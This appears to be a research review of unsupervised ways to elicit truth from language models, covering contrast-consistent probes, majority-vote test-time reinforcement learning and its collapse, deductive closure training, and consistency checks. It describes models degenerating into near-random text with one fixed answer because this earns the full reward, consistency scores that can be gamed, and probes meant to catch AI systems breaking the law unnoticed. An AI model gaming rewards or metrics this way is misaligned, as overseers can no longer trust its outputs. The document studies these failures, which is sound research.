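They used Llama 3.1 models to test CCS, PCA and prompts that reuse the model's own answers. They also trained a probe with gold labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, to see whether it would carry over to harder tasks. They didn't run ICM, which is slow, but in earlier work the reused-answer prompts had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

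To test prominent rival features, one experiment used questions about which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct and made a randomly chosen solution stand out.

| Added feature | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | less than 5 points |
| A change of tense | less than 2 points |

The data can also contain a property that a method may find instead of the correct answer. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched whether the comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

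Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, but as well as before or better when all of them were wrong. This is puzzling because subtracting the average activations should remove the information about truth in both cases. If every solution is wrong, for example, every text that calls its solution true is false, so falsehood is part of the average that the methods subtract.

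Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less (0.5 is chance), except the probe trained on comparing numbers. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The unbalanced data could not affect it because it was trained on a separate task.

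For questions without an answer, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the opinions. Let $G$ be the scores on maths and $P$ the scores on opinions, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. They measured the share of the total variance that comes from variation within the maths scores:

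$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if the opinions all get the same middling score. Every method without gold labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics, which makes the last term of the formula large. Reusing the model's answers led it to mark all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

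The study tested two "hopes", or possible remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in case some of them had found the truth. The second was to add gold labels from the easy task, either by training a probe on both objectives or by giving more weight to probes that did well on that task. Combining probes based on principal components helped on LIAR, where these combinations were the only methods whose answers matched the facts better than the politics. They did not overcome the rival feature in the online comments. Neither remedy scored above 0.75 on the computer commands when almost all the training data were safe, and neither fixed the overconfidence about political opinions.

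### Recognising success without labels

These results fit the view that the methods find truth when it is the most prominent feature that is consistent across the examples. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a feature is prominent is that a method found it, as with political leaning in LIAR. The explanation is better supported in the tests with random words and Alice's stated opinion, where researchers measured prominence separately. In plots of Chinchilla's activations from those tests, the data divided most clearly by the planted feature and less clearly by the sentiment of the reviews.

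Without gold labels, it is hard to check which feature a method has found. The proofs showed that a low loss does not identify the feature. Agreement between methods does not identify it either, since CCS, PCA and k-means could all pick up the same planted feature. Repeating the training helps only sometimes. The probes disagreed about the anti-capitalist Alice, which would have been a warning, but they agreed when Alice's opinion was explicit.

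Schouten and Bloem's method measures how consistent each direction is, without using labels. CCS tended to be unreliable on datasets where no single direction stood out, which can be a sign that several features are competing. When one direction does stand out, the method cannot confirm that it represents truth, because a planted feature could stand out just as clearly.

Another option is to read the examples with the most extreme scores. This exposed the sentiment direction in COPA, and it works if a person can recognise the pattern. A few gold labels, where available, would be better still. A probe that has learned a random word has only about a 1% chance of matching at least 16 of 20 gold labels, even if the user may reverse all its answers, while a probe that is 90% accurate has about a 96% chance.

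The published accuracies may also be somewhat higher than a user could achieve. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, used gold labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", and chose the layer on which CCS did best on the ordinary maths problems. The applications they have in mind include detecting when an AI system breaks the law in ways that people would not notice. A user there may have no gold labels for making these choices, or for discovering that the probe has learned something other than truth.

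## Training runs that reward the majority answer

The sharpening theorem describes how rewarding the majority answer affects each question separately. It does not predict overall accuracy when the same parameters are trained on thousands of questions. In published runs, accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes by as much as it would with gold labels. In long runs on many problems, it then tends to fall.

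### How test-time reinforcement learning works

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on one test at a time by repeating four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Select 32 of the samples and give each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
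4. Update the model so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

The average covers the samples for the same question. If 24 of the 32 samples match the pseudo-label, the average reward is 0.75. The matching samples score 0.25 above it and the others score 0.75 below it, so the update favours the majority answer. If all 32 match, every reward equals the average and the question has no further effect on the model.

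Other researchers have used the same reward on ordinary training sets and then measured accuracy on separate tests.

### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues reported large gains in mathematics. The table shows how often a single sampled answer was correct before and after training. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 contain competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
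|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8% → 83.2% | 7.9% → 24.0% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% → 63.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% → 89.3% | 26.9% → 46.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of MATH-500 problems right by majority vote over 64 samples. Training raised accuracy to 83.4%, so many of the majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. If training had only made the model give its original majority answers more consistently, accuracy would have stayed near 66.4%.

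Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, barely more than the 22.3% it solved of the hardest. Training raised these figures to 71.2% and 39.2%, and cut the average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. This suggests that the original model could often solve the easy problems but rambled or failed to state its answer in the required form. Wilson also cautions that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

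Training with majority rewards doesn't always raise accuracy as much as training with gold labels. Zuo and colleagues found that the two came close when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problems themselves, but Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a wider gap with Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 80.4% with majority rewards and 90.8% with gold labels, and on AIME 2024 the figures were 22.1% and 62.7%. These gaps overstate the difference in what the model learned about mathematics, because gold labels for the test problems let it memorise the answers.

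### Correct rewards from wrong votes

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most of the wrong answers differed from it.

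The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model solved these problems only about 13% of the time. Giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the pseudo-label is wrong, only wrong samples earn a reward. Yang and colleagues therefore dispute the favourable reading of lucky hits and argue that rewarding consistency makes the model converge too quickly. In their AIME 2024 run, agreement between samples rose much faster with majority rewards than with gold labels, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its limit.

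Lucky hits also become rarer as the model sharpens. Once nearly all samples give the same wrong answer, nearly all of them wrongly get a reward of 1.

### Rise and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. On two of the sets, majority rewards did about as well as gold labels. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy with majority rewards roughly doubled and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the level that gold labels eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while accuracy with gold labels kept improving slowly.

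The fall coincided with a sudden rise in agreement. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is one of the degenerate solutions that the proofs allow, and it earns the full reward. Training the same model on the MATH set for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training on majority rewards matched or beat training on gold labels. The majority reward then kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the accuracy on separate tests declined. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for departing from the original model, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable one collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through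 the data.

Some models collapse much sooner than others. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps for the share of correct rewards to fall below 1%. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on gold labels. He et al. propose this number of steps as an efficient way to choose a model for further training. They describe it as needing no gold labels, but they define a correct reward as one that matches the gold reward, so measuring it this way does require them.

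A collapse in mathematics may leave other abilities largely intact. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority answers did about as well on programming and general knowledge after the collapse as before. Their reasoning mostly kept its structure, and the damage was concentrated in the boxed final answer. But Shafayat and colleagues saw the reasoning turn into near-random text as well, so the extent of the damage probably varies between runs.

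### Rewards for confidence

Related methods reward a model for confidence in a single answer instead of agreement among several. He et al. compared four such rewards with the majority reward, and some failed in quite different ways.

One reward used the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. The model therefore learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's uncertainty over all the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict and lowers that average, so the model learned to repeat itself. Training with the fourth reward, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, degraded slowly, as it did with majority voting.

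He and colleagues also used a confidence reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. For 22 problems, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. These runs clearly show sharpening, but they are not direct evidence about majority votes.

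The model also improved on the same two problems when it trained on other problems whose rewarded answers were mostly wrong. Its confidence was already known to be higher for the correct answer on both, so the experiment may overstate how often training on mistakes corrects other answers.

### Small datasets

Collapse is less likely with a small set of problems. He and colleagues used majority rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

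Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 but only about once in the set of 16,384. Repeating questions therefore cannot be the cause of this kind of collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon settled on a fixed answer to nearly every problem. Its samples then all earned the same reward, which left little to learn from. In a large dataset, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its samples disagree, so training keeps pushing it toward a general way of making its answers agree, such as giving the same answer to every problem.

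He and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset makes local changes and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's output distribution had moved about half as far from the original as it did with 512 problems.

A more extreme run used 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct and agreement was still rising, so the false answers had become entrenched on those problems. The model's accuracy on two separate tests nevertheless improved.

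### When almost every majority is wrong

Wang and colleagues describe a more complete failure on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% accuracy, and almost all of its majority answers were wrong. During training, the average share of samples that gave the majority answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

This is a clear example of entrenchment, although the model had very little accuracy to lose. It doesn't conflict with the stable runs on small datasets, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems, while He and colleagues also looked at separate tests, where a model can improve even if all its answers to the training problems are wrong.

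Wang and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 with five models. They reported accuracy at the end of training. Reporting the best accuracy reached during training would have hidden late failures.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
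| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

The two models that began with almost no correct answers collapsed, and the two strongest roughly doubled or tripled their accuracy. The 3.3% in the middle is what a model would score if it always solved one of the 30 problems and never solved the others. With so few problems and models, the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The pattern fits the idea that rewarding the majority answer works only if the model has some initial accuracy.

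### Why wrong labels can cancel across a batch

Wilson attributes the early gains to wrong votes largely cancelling out. This explanation starts from the fact that a model learns from a whole batch of questions at once. In three models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, less than 1% of the change in a model's response to a question came from that question, and the rest came from the others in the batch.

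A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the questions Wilson analysed had a wrong majority answer. Wilson estimates that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

This works only if the errors don't all push in the same direction. Let $v_i$ be the change in the parameters that question $i$ calls for, written as a vector. Wilson measures how far $B$ such vectors share a direction by their mean pairwise alignment:

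$$\bar\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j}{(B-1)\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

If the vectors all have the same length, this is the average cosine of the angle between two of them. It is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated on average. The length of their sum follows from it, where $s$ is the root-mean-square length of a single vector:

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\right\|^2 = B s^2\left(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\right)$$

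When $\bar\rho = 0$, the length of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, because the vectors partly cancel. When $\bar\rho$ is positive, however small, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$.

Suppose the gold updates have an alignment of 0.02, the majority answer is wrong on 40% of the questions, and every vector has a length of 1.

| Questions in the batch | Sum of gold updates | Sum of unrelated errors | Sum of errors with alignment 0.02 |
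|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1,418 | 63 | 569 |

If 40% of the labels are wrong in a batch of 10,000 questions, unrelated errors add up to about 4% of the gold update. Errors that share a direction as strongly as the gold updates add up to 40% of it, and a larger batch would not reduce that percentage.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson measured an alignment of 0.022 for gold updates on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors of the majority vote had an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as random rewards.

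### Comparing majority and gold updates

It would be natural to compare the direction of the majority update with that of the gold update directly. However, even two gold updates point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions, with a cosine of between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. Wilson therefore splits the questions into two halves and corrects for this variation:

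$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

Here $X$ is the cosine between the majority update from one half and the gold update from the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between their majority updates. A $c_\infty$ of 1 means that, apart from the variation between questions, majority and gold rewards push the model in the same direction. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ was 0.360, $Y$ was 0.371 and $Z$ was 0.352, so $c_\infty$ was about 1.00.

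The estimates for all five models lay between 0.997 and 1.013 (they can exceed 1 by chance). Some have wide confidence intervals. For the same Llama model, the 95% interval ran from 0.92 to 1.07, and a true value of 0.92 would mean that the two directions differed by 23 degrees.

The comparison also leaves out questions on which the model's 16 samples were all right or all wrong, because gold labels produce no update there. This removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When Wilson put them back, the estimate for $c_\infty$ was still 0.985, but the part of the majority update that pointed away from the gold direction grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the gold update. Averaging it out would take more questions.

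### Random errors and a shared rule

Wilson then tested directly how much shared errors matter by corrupting the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One version reversed the rewards of randomly chosen responses. The other reversed a similar share of rewards using a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The table shows the resulting values of $c_\infty$.

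| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were reversed at random, the update still pointed in the gold direction, though this estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. When the shared rule reversed a similar proportion of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

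A short calculation explains the result for random errors. If each reward $r$ is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$$

The first $\varepsilon$ is the same for every sample, so it cancels when training subtracts the average reward from each reward. The expected update is therefore the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 30%, the expected update is 40% as large as the gold update and has the same direction.

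The shared rule shows that coherent errors can do much more harm than the same number of random ones. But the example is rather artificial, because the rule rewards short responses on every question. A false belief about bats would affect only questions about bats, and its errors might be less closely aligned.

### Why training on gold labels still ends ahead

Wilson trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same maths problems, once with majority rewards and once with gold labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority rewards and 26.2 points with gold labels. But the accuracy of a vote of 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority rewards, and to 84.5% with gold labels.

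Majority rewards therefore mainly made the model give its existing majority answers more reliably, while gold labels corrected more of the wrong ones. Majority rewards still corrected some, as cancellation predicts. Of 66 difficult test problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 (20%) had a correct one after 20 steps, compared with about 7% that changed from wrong to right between two sets of samples from the same model. Only 3 of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong.

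Updates that point in almost the same direction can still lead to different models if small differences build up. Wilson found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors at different steps, compared with 0.400 for gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. The gap between the majority reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points during the majority run, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the gold run.

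Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in accuracy, which suggests that errors failing to cancel within a batch did not cause the gap. Wilson has not identified the full cause.

### How cancellation can give way to collapse

Wilson's results and the collapses may reflect different stages of the same process, with Wilson's run ending before a collapse would have begun. That run lasted 26 steps of 256 problems each, or about 6,700 in total. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, or roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed. In Wilson's run, the model's answers did become much more varied after step 15, a change that Wilson did not analyse.

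Errors that start out unrelated can also become coherent. Suppose a model often guesses "1" when it is stuck. On a hard problem where the other answers are scattered, "1" might win the vote with 15% of the samples. If it wins on many such problems, training rewards the same guess on all of them, and it wins on more problems in the next round. At the end of this process, the model gives the same answer to everything, so its errors are almost completely coherent. This explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how aligned the errors are during a collapse.

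It does fit several of the results. Training should collapse sooner on hard datasets, because a common guess can win more of the votes, and Shafayat and colleagues did find an earlier collapse on DAPO than on the easier MATH set. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably. So did using fixed pseudo-labels from the original model, which prevents a common guess from winning more votes over time. But fixed labels may be less effective. At step 20 of Wilson's run, labels from the original model delivered 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. Many later methods instead try to identify unreliable majorities, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists several of these methods.

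Wilson expects repeated exposure to be harmful because the same errors return each time the model sees a question. Repetition probably does harm the model's answers to the repeated question, as the AIME 2025 run and the run on 32 false majorities suggest. But once the samples all agree, further repetition changes little, and a small dataset has few other questions for the damage to spread to. A large dataset makes each false answer less likely to become fixed through repetition, but it more strongly favors a single shortcut that works on every question.

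### Questions of fact

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a wrong answer to one problem usually does not help with the next. None of these runs trained a model on common misconceptions, so they do not show whether the errors would cancel out there.

GPQA-Diamond is probably the closest to a test of factual knowledge, although it also requires scientific reasoning. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, ordinary majority rewards changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.6 percentage points. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these changes could easily be due to chance. Several of the models also started close to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

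Wang and colleagues also used the 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.4% to 76.1%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would give.

Wilson predicts that majority rewards will do worse where many questions involve shared misconceptions. Popular belief is usually right across a broad set of factual questions, so a model that follows it would often be rewarded for correct answers. But if most of the questions were about myths, each reward for a false majority answer could reinforce the same habit of repeating what people commonly say.

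## Factual accuracy before and after consistency training

Rewarding a model for giving its majority answer makes its repeated answers to one question agree. Other methods train a model to make its answers to different factual questions consistent, so that a model which says Charlie Chaplin died in 1977 doesn't also say he lived in the 21st century. Several studies of these methods measured both consistency and accuracy. Accuracy rose in most of them, but gold labels or extra fine-tuning can explain much of the rise. In one study that trained a model on a consistency rule without any facts, accuracy fell slightly.

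### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used this idea to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. Their method starts from "seed" statements and has four steps:

1. Prompt the model for statements that the seed implies and for others that contradict it.
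2. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed.
3. Label every statement true or false, choosing the most probable combination that is consistent.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. In fact-checking tasks, the statements labelled false also serve as examples of claims to reject.

In the unsupervised version, the model writes the seeds itself and step 3 can reject them. In the supervised version, the seeds come from a trusted source and always count as true.

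Step 3 chooses the set of labels

$$T^* = \arg\max_T\; c(T)\prod_j p_\theta(t_j \mid r_j)$$

where $t_j$ is the label of statement $r_j$, and $c(T)$ is 1 for a consistent set and 0 otherwise. If the seed is true, its implications must all be true and its contradictions all false. If the seed is false, the other statements can have any labels. Pres and colleagues compare the procedure to one round of posterior regularisation, which finds the consistent answers closest to a model's current ones and trains the model towards them.

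The formula reduces to a simple test. Let $s$ be the model's probability that the seed is true. Let $D$ be the set of statements whose more probable label conflicts with the seed, and $d_j$ the probability of that label. The method accepts the seed if

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \prod_{j \in D} \frac{d_j}{1-d_j}$$

Statements that already fit the seed cancel out. They don't help it, but each one that conflicts with it counts against it.

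### How a false premise spreads

One of Akyürek and colleagues' examples is the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Suppose a model is 90% sure of this, 60% sure that the UK is famous for country music, and 70% sure that country music originated in the United States. (These percentages are invented.) The first and third claims cannot both be true, so the two best consistent labellings are:

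| UK origin | UK famous for it | US origin | Probability | Probability if the model is only 60% sure of UK origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| false | true | true | 0.042 | 0.168 |

At 90%, the method accepts the false premise and labels the US origin false, although the model had rated it as probably true. Fine-tuning then trains the model to reject the US origin. At 60%, the method rejects the premise but still keeps the claim that the UK is famous for country music, because a seed labeled false doesn't restrict the other statements.

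More objections could outweigh the false seed. The seed, held with 90% confidence, has odds of 9 to 1, and each objection held with 70% confidence has odds of about 2.3 to 1. The combined odds are 5.4 to 1 for two such objections, which is less than 9 to 1, and 12.7 to 1 for three, which is more. However, the objections may name other countries, and at most one of those can be right.

A model can also combine a false premise with true background knowledge to produce new errors. In a test of model editing, which means teaching a model new facts, one false statement linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, and the model inferred that Billups was born in Finland. When the researchers checked a sample of statements from this test, only 30–36% strictly followed from their premise, though 69–78% were plausible given it.

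The editing test shows how far false premises can spread to a model's other answers. Its questions, from a dataset called MQuAKE, require several steps of reasoning from a counterfactual statement, and an answer counts as correct if it follows from that statement. Llama answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on ten such statements, and 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 statements, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

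For a developer updating a model, this is a success, because a new fact should change the answers that depend on it. But falsehoods spread the same way, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method could be used to make models produce logically consistent false claims. The test fixed its false seeds as true, so it doesn't show how often the unsupervised version would accept a false seed.

### Accuracy with and without labels

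Akyürek and colleagues measured accuracy on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other things. For the supervised version, they drew 20 labelled claims and used the true ones as seeds. These are averages over three runs:

| Training | Statements generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (a few examples in the prompt) | – | 71.7% |
| Model's own seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
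| Unsupervised, without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| Unsupervised, full method | 586 | 83.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 labelled claims | – | 77.2% |
| Supervised, full method | 40 | 80.6% |
| Supervised and unsupervised data combined | 586 | 84.9% |

The consistency step raised accuracy by 6 points with the same number of generated statements, which is good evidence that choosing labels jointly can help. But training on the seeds alone raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and the full method's 11.8-point gain was not significantly better. Some of the gain may come from practice at the task, since even examples with random labels can bring out much of a model's existing ability.

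The unsupervised version did better than the supervised one, but it also had almost 15 times as many generated statements. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the value of labels.

Adding logical relations did not always help. In another experiment, the model wrote statements related to each unlabelled test claim, and training on these gave an accuracy of 84.5%. Adding implications and contradictions lowered it to 80.3%, while having the model double-check each logical link raised it to 85.5%. Accuracy probably fell without this check because many of the links were wrong. In a sample of 100 links from the supervised runs, the researchers judged 74 to be valid. Double-checking left 33, of which 27 were valid.

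They also tested the unsupervised version on 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", with one true claim in each pair. They reported overall accuracy, how often the model got both claims right, and how often it called both true. The other two rows below can be calculated from these figures.

| Model's answers to a pair | Before | After |
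|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| Both "true" | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Both "false" | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |

A consistent falsehood is a pair in which the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Such pairs became much rarer after training, which is encouraging. The fall in contradictions is less impressive than it looks, because pairs in which the model called both claims true fell by 15.2 points, but pairs in which it called both false rose by 9.2 points. Calling both claims false is not a contradiction, since Zendaya could have been raised in France, but one of the two answers is always wrong. The model called 58% of all the claims true before training and 46% afterwards, and this shift towards answering "false" would have removed some contradictions by itself.

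Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question $q$ under certain conditions. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer, $q_0$ a seed question that led the model to generate $q$, and $a_0^*$ the correct answer to $q_0$. If the model answers such seed questions correctly with probability at least $p^*$, the proof requires that

$$p^*\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_\theta(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0^*)\right] \ge p_\theta(a^* \mid q)$$

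Suppose the model answers $q$ correctly 60% of the time and its seed answers are right 80% of the time. The guarantee then applies only if seeing a correct seed answer raises the model's accuracy on $q$ to at least 75%. If only half of the seed answers are right, the required accuracy is 120%, so the guarantee cannot apply. Myths about a subject could easily make the seed answers this unreliable. The simplified version also leaves out the consistency step, so the proof shows how correct answers can improve related answers but not why consistency should select correct ones.

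### Logical rules with and without facts

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models directly on logical rules. One of their examples is "if a daffodil is a flower, then a daffodil is mortal". Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two statements. The answers break the rule only if the model accepts the first statement and rejects the second, so the loss is

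$$L = -\ln\left[1 - p_1(1-p_2)\right]$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, the answers break the rule with probability 0.72 and the loss is 1.27. Raising $p_2$ to 1 removes the loss, but so does lowering $p_1$ to 0, which would make the model answer that a daffodil is not a flower. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, that this loss "can hinder factuality".

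Their remedy was to add known facts. If the model must also label "a daffodil is a flower" as true, the only remaining solution is to label both statements as true, and the loss becomes $-\ln(p_1 p_2)$. The first statement now has a gold label, from which the rule determines the label of the second.

The rules can also contain claims about the world. One example in the 2024 paper is that all birds can fly, which would make a model wrong about penguins.

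In the 2025 paper, the facts and rules came from a collection called BeliefBank. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most of the true statements and few of the false ones. They measured negation consistency by how often a model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The results for Llama-2-7B on test facts were:

| Training | F1 | Negation consistency | Implication consistency |
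|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All of these combined | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on the negation rule alone improved negation consistency but lowered both accuracy (F1) and implication consistency. (The paper's text describes a 19% gain in accuracy, but its table shows a fall.) This shows that a model can become more consistent on the trained rule without becoming more accurate. The drop in F1 was small and comes from one model, so it doesn't show that such training usually does harm.

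Training on implications with known facts gave almost perfect accuracy, but the model nearly always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Combining the rules fixed this, though it lowered accuracy somewhat. It also raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.73 and negation consistency from 0.42 to 0.80 on the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

### Consistent forecasts

A forecaster that gives a 50% chance that Trump will be elected president and a 70% chance that someone else will be is inconsistent, and this can be detected before the election. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such inconsistencies indicate poor accuracy. They compared language models on ten consistency rules and on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

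The less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Combined measures of inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Correlations for individual rules varied more, with 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities on one set of questions and −0.36 for the negation rule on the other. Part of the overall relationship arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA.

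They then made one forecaster more consistent by adjusting its forecasts rather than training it. In the election example, the two answers imply chances of 50% and 30% for the same event, and their method would give about 40%. When applied to GPT-4o-mini, these adjustments reduced violations of the targeted rules but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

A short calculation suggests why. If a forecaster gives two estimates $a$ and $b$ of the same probability, replacing both with their average lowers the mean squared error by exactly

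$$\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

Averaging forecasts of 50% and 30% reduces the mean squared error by only 0.01. If Trump wins, the averaged forecast of 40% still has a squared error of 0.36. Averaging removes the disagreement between the two forecasts but leaves any error they share.

Paleka and colleagues left training on these rules to future work. They warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, for example by answering 50% to every question.

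### The same answer in every context

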